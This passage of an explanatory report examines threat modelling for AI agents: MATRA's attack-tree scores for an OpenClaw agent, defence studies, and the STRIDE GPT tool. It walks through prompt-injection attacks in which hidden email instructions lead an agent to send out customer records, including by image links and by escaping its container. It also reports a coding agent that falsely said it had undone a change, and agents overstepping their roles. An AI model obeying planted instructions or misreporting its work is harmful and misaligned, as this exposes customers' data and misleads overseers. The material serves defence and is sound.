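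The rule can badly misestimate probability. If an attacker has five independent routes to a goal, each with a 0.3 chance of success, the rule gives 0.3, but the chance that at least one works is 0.83. If an attack needs four independent steps, each with a 0.5 chance of success, the rule gives 0.5, but the chance that all four succeed is 0.06. *MATRA* acknowledges that several moderate paths can add up to more risk than the score suggests. It tells analysts to look at all feasible routes as well as the easiest one, but gives no formula for combining them.

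### The theft of customer data

In the main example, a malicious customer sends a support email with instructions hidden in an attachment. The agent reads it, looks up other customers' records and sends them out, all in one turn.

| Set-up | Steering the agent | Getting data out | Likelihood × impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| Commands run in a container with no network access | High | High | 3 × 3 | 9 |
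| Container, email allow-list and cleaned replies | High | Low | 1 × 3 | 3 |

A container is a closed-off environment that limits what the programs inside it can reach. Cutting its network access stops the agent from uploading the records with a command. But OpenClaw's tool for sending messages runs outside the container, so the agent can still email the records. It can also send them out through an image link in its Telegram reply, as in the support assistant's tree, because Telegram fetches images without anyone clicking. Two routes are still rated High, so the highest value for the objective does not change.

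The score falls only when the developer deals with both remaining routes. An allow-list restricts the addresses the agent can email, and a cleaning step removes or rewrites suspicious web addresses in its replies. Steering stays High because this agent, like the support assistant, has to read customers' emails.

The risk score of 3 is questionable. Under the method's own tables, a route with a Low residual likelihood still rates Moderate if the attacker has all the skill the route requires, which would make the risk 6. So a score of 3 is correct only if every way out is at least somewhat beyond the customer's skill. But the researchers chose this scenario partly because it takes no technical sophistication beyond writing a convincing message.

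The tree may also lack a branch. The researchers note that OpenClaw's browser, like its message tool, runs outside the container, and that its routes for getting data out still work when network access is removed. Neither the email allow-list nor the cleaning of replies controls which pages the browser opens. The support assistant's tree has no branch for sending data out through a page request. If the agent can do this, the objective goes back to High and the risk to 9.

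### Do limits on the agent work better than filters?

The researchers conclude that the most effective controls limit what a hijacked agent can do, and that filters for hostile text should not be the main defence. Their scores cannot establish this because the ratings assume it. They rate steering as High in every set-up, since no known defence eliminates prompt injection. If they had assumed that a filter lowered it to Moderate, the default risk would have dropped from 9 to 6 with no limits on the agent.

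Cheng and Tsao (2026) provide better evidence in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* because they attacked a running agent. They took 22,899 different attack emails from a public contest in which entrants tried to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. An OpenClaw agent using GPT-5 mini, with no added defences, resisted 97.2% of them. Cheng and Tsao then replayed the 649 successful emails against three defences.

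| Defence | Successful attacks out of 649 |
|---|---|
| None | 649 |
| The agent turns each email into a structured summary | 92 |
| One agent reads email and a separate agent sends it | 2 |
| Both | 0 |

The reading agent has no tool for sending email, so an email that hijacks it cannot make it send anything. The attacker would have to influence the second agent through the first one's summary. That was rare in the test, but nobody wrote emails designed to do it. With both defences in place, traces of the attacks still reached 63.7% of the summaries, and an attacker who knows the design could try to exploit them. Some of the 649 emails might also have failed on a second try without any defence, because the model's responses vary.

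The High rating for steering is consistent with the 97.2% figure, because at a success rate of 2.83% per email, a hundred independent attempts would have about a 94% chance of at least one success.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026), a review, supports the same conclusion. In one study it covers, attackers who adapted to the defences bypassed all twelve more than 90% of the time. In another, a system that restricted agents' privileges cut successful attacks from 41.2% to 2.2%. The two studies involved different attackers, so the gap between their figures is weaker evidence than it appears. The review also describes Meta's "Rule of Two", under which an agent should not have access to untrusted input, sensitive data and outside communication at the same time. In a tree like the one for stolen data, following this rule removes a condition the attack requires.

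A limit works this way only if it is enforced outside the model. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a system of six cooperating agents whose prompts told them to refuse requests outside their roles. Four of the six overstepped their roles under at least one attack. A gateway that instead blocked any tool call outside an agent's role stopped every attempt at privilege escalation in the test.

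The agent must also be unable to change or disable the gateway. MITRE (2026) describes a catalogued OpenClaw flaw that let an attacker change the agent's settings once someone clicked a malicious link. The attacker could then turn off the requirement for user confirmation and escape the container. An analyst who rates an attack's residual likelihood as Low because of such a control should check whether the agent can switch the control off.

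The October 2026 benchmark by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, complicates the case against text-level defences. They ran 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on long tasks with hostile instructions planted in files, settings and program output. On a subset of cases where attacks often succeeded, separate models that screen for unsafe text still let about 44% through. Strengthening the agent's own instructions cut the rate of successful attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%, though it also reduced task completion by an amount that varied between models. One attack in seven is still too many for an agent with access to customer records, but the reduction is large and the change is easy to make.

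Nguyen and colleagues' agents act only by running shell commands, so there is no separate email tool to remove. Their developers would have to set limits in the network, the file system or the database account instead. OpenClaw has both a shell and separate tools, and the stolen-data tree shows that it needs limits in several places.

### Harm without an attacker

The second detailed example has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings that are more than 90 days old. The agent writes a database command that runs without errors but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to refund completed payments, and the revenue reports are wrong.

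In this tree, too, the model must behave unexpectedly and the resulting action must take effect. The researchers rate the first as Moderate and the second as High, because the agent can change anything in the database. The lower value is Moderate, so the risk is 2 × 3 = 6. If the developer gives the agent a read-only database account, the second rating drops to Low and the risk to 3. The container makes no difference here because the agent needs access to the database to do its job.

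Accidents are scored differently from attacks. They don't depend on an attacker's skill, so the analyst rates how likely the event is, and the result can't exceed that rating. A Moderate chance of a wrong command stays Moderate even with no controls, whereas a Moderate fit for an attack with no controls becomes High. Scored as an attack, the faulty update would have gone from 9 to 6 instead of from 6 to 3. The cap makes sense because a lack of controls doesn't make a model err more often, but an attacker can exploit it. However, a 6 for an accident doesn't mean quite the same as a 6 for an attack, which matters when a manager ranks both in one list.

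The impact rating is also debatable. The researchers rated accidental damage to the database as Moderate and deliberate damage as High, and the method gives each scenario the highest rating from any source. If accidental damage kept its Moderate rating, it would score 4 by default and 2 with the read-only account.

With the read-only account, the agent can no longer cancel bookings, a loss the score leaves out. The researchers also suggest keeping write access but having a person confirm each change before the database makes it final. That would preserve the feature, but the safeguard works only if the person notices that the command affects far more bookings than expected. The read-only account protects the data only if the agent has no other way to log in. In the example, the developer would have to move a file containing the live database's credentials out of the workspace.

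Records of real accidents suggest that such harms deserve as much attention as attacks. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 problem reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures in ordinary use. They rated 326 of these as high or critical in severity, and 170 involved lost data. In one case, a developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code and change nothing else. It changed a settings file, which stopped the system from starting, and then wrongly reported that it had undone the change. A control that relied on the agent's own account of its actions would have failed.

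These reports cannot replace the Moderate rating with a number, because they do not include how many tasks went well. They help an analyst find harms missing from an analysis. In another case, Claude Code set up an oversized cloud database, and the developer discovered the mistake six months later from a $2,400 bill. The OpenClaw analysis would not have covered this harm, since none of its seven assets is the developer's money.

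### How far the scores can be trusted

*MATRA* rates the OpenClaw set-up on paper and does not report carrying out an attack on it. Every rating is an expert's judgement, which the paper defends on the grounds that the scales are coarse and anyone can check each rating in the tree. Both points matter because, in the example of the customer's skill, a single judgement separates a 3 from a 6.

Coarse scales avoid false precision, but they also hide differences. A scenario with High impact can score only 3, 6 or 9, and eight of the nine OpenClaw scenarios have High impact. A control that nearly eliminates the risk gets the same score of 3 as one that is merely good.

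A finer scale does not necessarily distinguish branches better. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, apply the same highest-then-lowest rule to a healthcare assistant, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the standard severity scale for software flaws. They rate how easily an attacker can carry out each step, combine the steps, and add a fixed amount for the impact. Of the 15 branches they tabulate, 13 score 7.5 out of 10 before any controls. They attribute this to the standard's small set of permitted values and to their focus on serious attacks over a network, and they use the scores mainly to compare controls. The comparison for prompt injection is as follows.

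| Controls | Ease of reaching the prompt | Ease of injecting instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Secure users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 6.5 |
| Secure all five ways of reaching the prompt | 1.62 | 2.22 | 5.3 |
| Guardrails on the prompt only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Secure all five, and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Each score is the lower of the two ease values plus 3.60 for impact, rounded up. Human approval does not change the score once the five entry points are secure, although Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend it as a last resort.

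The comparison depends on how the tree is arranged. The five ways in are a stolen login, a compromised computer, a malicious user, a stolen key and an intercepted connection. Someone who plants instructions in an outside medical knowledge base needs none of them. The tree includes this attack but places it behind those five, so securing them appears to make this attack harder too. If it had its own branch, the overall score would stay at 7.5 however well the hospital protected its accounts, and the case for guardrails would be stronger. The comparison was also done on paper, without live attacks.

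Attack trees also leave out techniques that the analysts don't know about and their catalogues don't list. When MITRE investigated four OpenClaw incidents and demonstrations in early 2026, it found seven techniques that ATLAS did not yet list. An analyst who had built a tree from ATLAS the month before would have left them out. Still, a tree shows where a new technique belongs, so the analyst can see which harms to reassess.

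The method has so far been tried on only one system, which has a single agent. When several agents pass messages to each other, each message is a possible route for hostile instructions. In the six-agent test, having agents sign their messages and reject unsigned ones cut successful attacks of this kind from 31% to 2.8%. An attack tree for such a system becomes repetitive, because the same compromised agent can be a step towards many harms. An attack graph fits better because different paths can share a step. *ATAG* (2025) adapts an existing program for generating such graphs to systems of AI agents, and its developers used it on two applications.

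Measured success rates could eventually replace some of the expert ratings. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) divides an agent's behaviour into single calls to the model and pairs each attack route with the attacker's objective at that point. An analyst can chain these pairs into a longer attack, much as in an attack tree, and testers can try each pair on the model the agent uses. Fewer measurements exist for controls. Of the 22 studies of agent security that *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) reviewed, only seven reported a concrete test of a defence.

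## How does STRIDE GPT produce a threat model?

The OpenClaw analysis needed people who knew agents, attack catalogues and NIST's guide to risk assessment, and most software teams have no one with that knowledge. Matthew Adams wrote STRIDE GPT so that a developer could describe an application and have a language model do the first search for threats.

Adams has worked as a security architect at Santander UK and as head of security enablement at Citi. In an interview, SE Radio's *Matthew Adams on AI Threat Modeling and STRIDE GPT* (2024), he says the idea came to him around the time ChatGPT was released, when he was looking for a good use for the new models in security. He thought threat modelling was valuable but that many teams struggled with it, and he had sat through many half-day workshops that began with a blank sheet and an explanation of what a threat is. He estimates that an adequate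 threat model of an ordinary company system takes 20 to 25 hours by hand. Based on his experience rather than measurement, he thinks the tool saves at least three quarters of that time, even with half a day spent checking its output.

STRIDE GPT is free and open source. Users supply their own key for a model provider and pay that provider for each call, or they run a model on their own computer. In mid-October 2026, the project page listed version 0.20, released on 26 September, as the latest. The tool has changed so much that a test means little without the version number.

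| Version | Main addition |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | Attack trees |
| 0.3 | Suggested controls |
| 0.7 | Architecture diagrams as input |
| 0.8 | DREAD risk scores and test cases |
| 0.10 | Reading the README and key files of a code repository |
| 0.15 | OWASP's lists for language-model applications and for agents |
| 0.16 | A command-line program with an agent that explores code |
| 0.17 | Technique numbers from MITRE ATT&CK and ATLAS |
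| 0.18 | A diagram editor and generated data flow diagrams |
| 0.20 | A check of quoted code against the actual files |

Version 0.16 of STRIDE GPT came out on 25 May 2026, according to *Recent updates for stride-gpt* (2026), a feed from PyPI, the public index of Python software. It split the tool into a web page where the user describes an application and a command-line program that also accepts a folder of code.

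### From a description to a list of threats

The simple route has barely changed since the early versions. According to Adams's slides, *Practical applications for generative AI in cybersecurity*, the tool fills in a prompt template with the application's details, sends it to a model, and gets an answer in JSON. JSON is a text format with named fields, so an ordinary program can turn the answer into a table.

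The user starts by typing a description of the system, pasting one from existing documentation, or uploading a picture of the architecture, which a separate model call turns into text. Since version 0.18, they can also draw the system in an editor inside the tool. The program reads the components, connections and trust boundaries from the drawing's file, so no model has to interpret a picture.

The same version can draft a data flow diagram from the description. After the user corrects the draft and ticks a box, the program adds the diagram to later prompts as the authoritative account of the system. The user's review is the best point to catch a misunderstanding, because an error in the diagram would affect everything the model writes afterwards. The step is optional, though, so a user can go straight from the description to a list of threats.

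STRIDE GPT also collects a few facts through a short form. Batista (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Automated Threat Modeling*, a master's thesis from Porto, shows what she entered for SUNDIAL, a platform that stores sustainability data for a Portuguese research institute. Her description runs to several paragraphs and includes the version of each main piece of software, the 15-day lifetime of login tokens, and what each kind of user may do. In the form, she recorded that SUNDIAL is a web application that does not face the internet, that its most sensitive data is confidential, and that users log in with more than one factor.

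Batista also reproduces the prompt that STRIDE GPT used at the time. She divides it into four parts.

- **Persona.** The model should act as a security expert with more than 20 years of experience in STRIDE.
- **Task.** It should analyse the code summary, the README file and the description, and list threats specific to the application.
- **Goal.** For each STRIDE category it should give three or four credible threats "if applicable", each with a scenario that fits the details supplied.
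- **Output format.** It should return JSON with two fields. One holds the threats, each with a type, a scenario and a potential impact. The other holds suggestions for improving the description.

The length of STRIDE GPT's threat list depends on the six STRIDE categories, not on the size of the system, because the prompt doesn't take the model through the diagram element by element. At three or four threats per category, the list has 18 to 24 threats whether the application has two processes or fifty. By contrast, STRIDE per element considers each element in turn, so the support assistant's nine elements produced 32 candidate threats, and the list grew to 46 when the diagram grew.

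The quota also pushes the model to spread threats evenly across the STRIDE categories. Batista's threat model of SUNDIAL, which she made by hand, has 17 threats: two each for spoofing, tampering and repudiation, three for denial of service, and four each for information disclosure and elevation of privilege. A model that follows the prompt exactly will list at least one more spoofing threat than she found. That may be a real threat she missed, or the model may have added it to fill the quota.

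Adams told SE Radio that the tool draws on the general security knowledge the model learned in training. A short description is therefore enough to get a plausible answer, but the user has to supply anything specific to the company.

### What goes in and what comes out

If an application contains a model, the user can set its type to "generative AI" or "agentic AI". The generative setting includes OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications, and the agentic setting adds OWASP's list for agents. STRIDE GPT assigns each agent risk to one of the six STRIDE letters, whereas *ASTRIDE* gives such attacks a separate letter.

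With the agentic setting on, the model also checks the description for common designs and applies threats that go with them. Adams took the idea from MAESTRO, a framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

| Design | Examples of threats that go with it |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Poisoned document stores, leaks between customers |
| Several agents | One agent posing as another, altered messages |
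| Running code | Escape from the container, malicious generated code |
| Outside tools | Rogue tool providers, compromised suppliers |
| Lasting memory | Poisoned memories, leaks between sessions |
| Acting without supervision | Runaway loops, agents that get round human oversight |

The model should then connect these into chains. In the release notes' example, a poisoned document hijacks an agent's goal, which leads to misuse of a tool and then to stolen data. This partly addresses the problem Hernan and colleagues described, where threats appear only when parts are combined.

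The model can recognise only the designs that the description mentions. Suppose the shop describes its support assistant as follows. Both tables below are invented examples, not output from the tool.

| Field | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| Description | Customers type questions on our website. The application looks up passages in a store of help documents and customer reviews, adds them to the question, and sends the result to a model that another company hosts. |
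| Type | Generative AI application |
| Most sensitive data | Confidential |
| Faces the internet? | Yes |
| Login | None |

Some of the entries that come back might look like this.

| Threat type | Scenario | Potential impact |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | An attacker posts a review that contains instructions. The application retrieves it for another customer's question, and the assistant sends that customer to a false refund page. | Customers hand payment details to the attacker. |
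| Information disclosure | A customer types a card number into the chat, and the application passes it to the company that hosts the model. | Card data leaves the shop's control. |
| Repudiation | A customer complains about a refund the assistant promised, and the shop has no record of the prompt behind the reply. | The shop cannot settle the dispute. |

The suggestions field might also include a suggestion that the shop specify who can write to the document store. The first diagram of the assistant left out this writer.

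Each entry gives a cause and a consequence, so it is easier to discuss than "P1 can be tampered with". The tampering entry describes the review attack, which an element-by-element search can miss. But the model could write it only because the shop's description mentioned the reviews. If the description had just said "a chatbot that answers customers' questions", it would not have shown that the prompt contains text written by strangers.

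### Controls, tests and DREAD scores

Once the tool has listed the threats, the user can ask for controls, test cases and risk scores, each of which takes another model call. The controls are the outputs most likely to fail to reflect the company's circumstances. When SE Radio's interviewer described a hobby project with internal data and a single company-wide login, the tool recommended a second login factor as well, which she thought excessive. Adams replied that a model has no information about how much risk an organisation accepts or what its policies require unless someone supplies it. STRIDE GPT's documentation includes a guide to adding a company's own standards to the prompts.

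The test cases are in Gherkin, a notation that states a starting condition, an event and an expected result. For the review attack, a case could read:

- **Given** a review that tells the assistant to send people to an outside refund page
- **When** a customer asks how to get a refund
- **Then** the reply links only to the shop's own pages

Someone still has to turn this into a program that runs the check. One run may be enough for an ordinary web form, but here the tester would have to repeat the question many times with different wordings of the review, because the model may ignore the planted text on one try and follow it on the next.

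To rank the threats, STRIDE GPT uses DREAD, the Microsoft scoring method that Mauri and Damiani applied to the solar company. Its five scores, each from 1 to 10, answer these questions:

- **Damage:** how bad is the harm?
- **Reproducibility:** how reliably does the attack work again?
- **Exploitability:** how little effort and skill does it take?
- **Affected users:** how many people does it hurt?
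- **Discoverability:** how easily can an attacker find the weakness?

Two threats to the support assistant, with invented scores, show how the average of the five can mislead.

| Threat | Damage | Reprod. | Exploit. | Affected | Discov. | Average | Average without discoverability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions run up the shop's bill for the model | 3 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 10 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
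| A review sends customers to a false refund page | 9 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 6.8 | 7.25 |

The shop should deal with the bill before the fraud according to the usual average, but the order reverses if the average leaves out discoverability. There is a good argument for leaving it out, because a hidden weakness gets a lower score even though it still exists and a single blog post can make it public.

Averaging also causes a problem, because damage counts for only a fifth of the total. A threat that does almost no harm, scoring 1 for damage and 10 on everything else, still averages 8.2. *MATRA* multiplies likelihood by impact, so a threat with Low impact can score at most 3 out of 9, however easy the attack is.

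The language model bases its scores only on the description. If the description omits that an employee reads every review before publication, or that the shop's contract caps its bill, the scores won't reflect those facts. The shop can use the ranking to decide what to discuss first, but it should replace the scores for damage and affected users with its own.

### Reading the code

The command-line program can work from the code instead of a description. The user points it at a folder, and it runs in four stages.

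1. **Planning.** The program gives a model a sample of files from across the folder. The model divides the code into subsystems, such as login and payments, and notes what to look for in each. It also classifies the application as an ordinary web application, one that uses generative AI, or an agent. The user can review the plan before the run continues.
2. **Exploration.** An agent examines each subsystem in turn. It can list folders, search for text and read numbered lines of a file, and it chooses its next step from what it has just read. For each threat, it has to quote the code that shows the problem. The program looks for the quotation in the file and records the line numbers. If it cannot find the passage, it keeps the threat and marks the evidence as unverified.
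3. **Synthesis.** A model goes through the findings from all the subsystems and looks for threats that cut across them.
4. **Drawing.** A model produces a data flow diagram of the whole system.

STRIDE GPT produces the diagram last, whereas a human team draws it first and studies it to find threats. STRIDE GPT's diagram therefore helps readers of the report but plays no part in finding the threats.

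STRIDE GPT can split the work between two models. The stronger one, called the architect, does the planning and synthesis. A cheaper worker model does the exploration, which takes most of the calls. The project's sample report, on a fictional payments service, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as architect and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as worker. It lists 34 model calls and 58 uses of the file tools for only two subsystems. The quality of the evidence is limited by how well the worker reads the code, so a test of this route has to name both models.

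The sample report contains five threats. Three of them show what the route adds.

| Threat type | Scenario | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | The service takes the payment amount from a field the customer's program supplies and does not compare it with the order. | Payment code, lines 42–44 |
| Information disclosure | The service writes full card numbers to a log when a payment fails. | Payment code, lines 88–91 |
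| Denial of service | Nothing limits the rate of payment requests, so an attacker can exhaust the payment processor's quota and the database connections. | None; a threat across both subsystems |

The first two entries describe vulnerabilities as well as threats. The threat is that customers underpay, and the vulnerability is in three particular lines of code. A programmer can open the file and check the claim, which takes far less time than judging a general scenario. The third entry is about something missing, so a programmer can't confirm it by looking at a particular line.

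This precision is possible only once the code exists. Part of the appeal of threat modelling is that changes are easy while the design is still a sketch, and at that stage STRIDE GPT can work only from a description. Code can also omit relevant facts. For example, the support assistant's files would show that reviews go into the prompt, but not whether an employee reads them first. Adams would like even small code changes to trigger a threat model, perhaps at every commit. The command-line program makes this technically possible, but cost may prevent it. The project warns that a full run on a large codebase with a leading model can be expensive, and it lets users cap the number of calls.

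Because of the cap, an empty result doesn't always mean that a subsystem has no threats. Since version 0.20, the report therefore states for each subsystem whether the agent finished, ran out of budget, gave an unreadable answer, crashed or never started.

The agent needs to know about AI attacks that may be newer than its training data. STRIDE GPT provides this knowledge on reference cards, short texts that the agent can list and open when they seem relevant. The cards cover OWASP's two lists, insider threats, and the techniques in ATT&CK and ATLAS. An agent examining a plain web shop can skip the card on AI agents, which keeps its prompt short.

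The two MITRE cards also need updating. Version 0.17 added them, using ATT&CK 17.1 and the May 2026 edition of ATLAS. MITRE has since published a new version of ATT&CK, and ATLAS now changes every month. Updating the cards only requires running the project's script, which rebuilds them from MITRE's own files.

The MITRE cards include an instruction to use only the technique numbers they list, which stops the agent from inventing any, but it can still pick the wrong one. In the sample report, payment card numbers in the log are labelled "Credentials In Files", a technique for finding stored passwords and keys, although card numbers are not login credentials.

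The agent is a language model that reads text other people wrote, so it is open to prompt injection. An attacker could add a comment to a third-party software package saying that a security team has already approved the file. The agent's tools only read files, and since version 0.20 they refuse to open the folders where version-control systems sometimes keep passwords, so the agent has little power that an attacker could misuse. The more likely harm is that the report omits a threat. The check on quotations cannot catch an omission, because it tests only the threats that the agent reports.

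### Attack trees without AND and OR

STRIDE GPT has drawn attack trees since version 0.2. The model builds the tree from the application's details, so the tree and the list of threats can disagree. At first many diagrams failed to display because of syntax errors, and in version 0.7 Google's models could not produce trees because of safety restrictions. Adams reworked the feature in versions 0.4 and 0.11. The model now returns JSON, which the program converts into Mermaid, a text notation for diagrams.

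The release notes describe these repairs to the format, but neither they nor the rest of the project page mentions AND or OR. *AegisShield* (2025) presents a threat modelling tool that grew out of STRIDE GPT's code, and prints its adapted attack-tree prompt. Under this prompt, the model should produce several levels of threats and sub-threats, following an example in which plain arrows lead from each node to more specific attack vectors. AegisShield's documentation puts the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability at the root and organises the tree by the six STRIDE categories. The prompt's description of the tree includes no instruction to show whether an attacker needs one branch or all of them.

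A tree like this lists attack paths, but nobody can calculate the chance or cost of an attack from it without AND and OR labels. In the support assistant's tree for stolen customer records, the chance of steering the assistant was 0.6 and the chance of getting the data out was 0.8. An AND joined them, so the combined chance was 0.48 and the cheapest attack cost 15. Without that label, a reader may take the two branches for alternatives. The chance then becomes 1 − (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.92, and the cheapest attack costs 5, which covers the outgoing message but not steering the assistant to send it.

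In *Threat Trees* (2014), an appendix to Shostack's book, every tree is an OR tree, so success at any node is enough. That suits a checklist of ways to do one thing, such as impersonating a user, but not prompt injection against an agent, which needs both a way in and a way out.

Mermaid is plain text, so a team can add the labels itself. For each node with several children, the team checks whether completing one child is enough for the attacker to reach the node's goal. If not, it types AND into the node. In a tree sorted by STRIDE category, the planted text and the leak sit on different branches, so the analyst has to move them under the same node before labelling it.

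Even without numbers, the plain tree is useful because it can show a team a route it had not thought of. The team can then easily copy that route into a properly built tree.

### Tests of trees that language models wrote

Gadyatskaya and Papuc published an early study testing ChatGPT on attack trees in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. Models have changed so much since then that the study is now mainly of historical interest. Work from 2026 covers three different tasks: extracting an attack from a written discussion, drawing an attack that has already taken place, and inventing attacks on a system from its code.

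For the first task, *SynAT* (2026) combines a language model with a component that picks out events and the relations between them. The researchers used 5,070 security posts from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and 2,350 problem reports from GitHub. They measured extraction with the F1 score, which is high only if a program finds most of the right items and few wrong ones. SynAT scored 80.93% for events and 87.81% for relations, and its trees were closer to the reference trees than those of competing methods. These results are weak evidence about STRIDE GPT, because people had already written down the attacks.

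*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) covers the second task, but with attack graphs instead of trees. Several models and a person each drew a graph of the same security exercises. For one exercise, GPT-4o's graph had 4 nodes, Grok 4's had 5, o3's had 6, Claude Sonnet 4's had 8 and the person's had 9. Every graph included the exercise's only vulnerability. The researchers called GPT-4o's graph overly simple and praised Claude Sonnet 4's for including the failed attempts and the final report. More nodes are not always better, since a graph should summarise an exercise, not replay it. Still, the models differed widely on an easy task, and all four models are now old.

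*ThreatForest* comes closest to what STRIDE GPT's users want, because it starts from a repository and has to work out the threats itself. The system, developed at Amazon Web Services, splits the work among a series of agents. One agent describes the application, another writes the threats, and one agent per threat builds an attack tree whose inner nodes are labelled AND or OR. Ordinary programs check the format between stages and send faulty output back. At three points, a person can correct the result before the next stage uses it.

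The developers ran STRIDE GPT on seven sample applications, from a travel-booking site to a system for managing access rights. It produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models scored the output against 16 criteria, and another model then challenged the scores and could only lower them. The threats, attack trees and controls scored between 0.63 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

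The raters agreed most of the time, but models with similar training can miss the same errors. The developers also used expert review, and they do not claim that the trees are formally sound. At one minute a step, an expert would need four hours to check the 240 steps for a single application, about the half-day that Adams allows for a whole threat model.

ThreatForest's weakest part was the link from each step to a numbered technique in a catalogue such as ATT&CK. It uses a small language model to compare the wording of a step with the wording of each technique, and the panel found only 29% of the matches defensible. When the developers gave the whole job to the main model in a single call, without dividing it among agents, 63% of the matches were defensible. The quality of individual items was also as good or better with the single call, but the chain of agents had broader coverage and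 produced more uniform results.

STRIDE GPT's simple route makes one call for each output, and ThreatForest's result gives no reason to expect worse individual entries from it than from sending an agent through the code. The reasons to use an agent are coverage and quotations that a programmer can check.

None of these scores shows whether an AND in the tree should have been an OR, and a format check accepts either. *Is my attack tree correct?* (2017) describes a test that would. The analyst builds a formal model of the system as a set of states and the moves between them. The paper defines several degrees of agreement between a goal in the tree and the steps below it, which a program can check against the model. This is practical for a lock or a login page, which has few states. For the support assistant, someone would have to write down every way a language model might respond to a sentence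 in a review, so a person has to judge the AND and OR labels on that part of the tree.

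## How do generated threat models compare with experts' work and known weaknesses?

A list of threats is harder to check than the AND and OR labels in an attack tree, because the reader has to think of what is missing as well as read what is there. Nobody has a complete list of the threats to any real system, so researchers score a generated threat model against a substitute. Some use a reference threat model that people made for the same system, and others use an application with known weaknesses. Generators have mostly scored poorly against the reference models and well on the applications with known weaknesses.

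### Precision, recall and coverage

Suppose an expert lists 10 threats to the shop's support assistant and a generator lists 20. Eight of the generator's entries each match a different threat on the expert's list.

- **Recall** is the share of the reference that the generator found, here 8 / 10 = 80%.
- **Precision** is the share of the generator's entries that match the reference, here 8 / 20 = 40%.

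The other 12 entries count as errors. But suppose a second expert reads them and decides that six are real threats the first expert overlooked. The reference then has 16 threats, and the generator found 14 of them. Its recall rises to 88% and its precision to 70%, although its output has not changed. The first expert's recall is 10 / 16 = 63%.

A long list of threats can have high recall even if few of its entries are relevant. In the healthcare experiment with ThreatFinderAI, one participant's list of 1,668 entries had 100% recall but less than 3% precision.

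**Coverage** is recall measured against known weaknesses. If testers know of five weaknesses in the support assistant and the generated threats describe four of them, coverage is 80%. One broad entry, such as "an attacker reads other customers' orders", can cover several weaknesses. Entries that cover none do not affect the score, however many there are.

All three measures require someone to decide what counts as a match. A rule-based tool prints "User can be spoofed". In an example from Verreydt and colleagues, a language model writes that an attacker could fool facial recognition with a photograph or video of the user. Only a lenient scorer would match the two. The choice of method also changes the reference. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues recorded data poisoning as tampering because the AI-as-a-service framework in their comparison had no entry for it. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov (2025),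 in *ThreMoLIA*, wrote that the field had no agreed benchmark for threat models.

### Six tools against novices and experts

Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, scored 56 threat models that six tools had generated for two complex applications with biometric authentication, which recognises people by physical traits. They built four baselines to represent the work of novice and expert human threat modellers. They then matched the generated threats to those in the baselines using a sentence transformer, a model that turns sentences into vectors so that their meanings can be compared.

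The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and were especially bad at finding expert-level threats. The differences between tools were due about equally to how each tool prompted its model and how well the model could reason.

Automatic matching may explain part of the low scores, because a program can miss a match when two people word the same threat differently. It is less likely to explain why the tools did worse on expert-level threats, since the same program also scored novices' threats. The weaker result on expert-level threats is therefore more informative than the overall scores, although experts may write longer or more specific descriptions, which are harder to match.

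*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, a 2025 conference paper, reached a similar conclusion with more systems. It tested OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with a total of 745 known threats, using either a single agent or two working together. The models found some plausible threats that were not in the reference, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work.

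Those systems had about 31 known threats each. STRIDE GPT's default prompt asks for at most 24 threats, so if each entry matched only one known threat, its recall on a system of that size could be at most about 77%.

### AegisShield and the 15 case studies

Grofsky (2025) used GPT-4o to test AegisShield, a tool developed from STRIDE GPT's code. He collected 243 threats that researchers had identified using STRIDE in 15 published case studies, which covered areas such as healthcare, finance and industrial control. AegisShield then modelled each system 30 times and listed 18 threats per run, three for each STRIDE category, for a total of 8,100.

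A program compared each expert threat with the three generated threats of the same category in each run. It scored the similarity of all 243 × 3 × 30 = 21,870 pairs on a scale where 1 means identical meaning, and the average was 0.51. This average is a poor measure of quality because most pairs describe different threats, so even an exact copy of an expert's list would produce many low scores.

In Grofsky's main test, a run succeeded if at least one pair scored 0.7 or more. A case study passed if significantly more than half of its 30 runs succeeded, and 14 of the 15 did. The exception, a system in the energy sector, had 19 successful runs.

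This test is easy to pass because a run needs to match only one expert threat. One of the case studies has 32 expert threats, so every run had 96 chances to produce a good match.

Grofsky's figures also imply that recall was at most 22%. Only 1,594 of the comparisons reached 0.7, and across 30 runs the tool had 243 × 30 = 7,290 chances to find an expert threat. Recall would be 1,594 / 7,290 = 22% if every good match involved a different one of these chances, and lower otherwise. By the same reasoning, precision was at most 1,594 / 8,100 = 20%.

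These caps depend heavily on the threshold. Grofsky cites 0.5 to 0.7 as the usual range for judging two texts similar, so 0.7 is strict. He also tried other sentence models. One missed obvious matches and another gave very high scores to threats with little in common, so a different model could have changed AegisShield's result.

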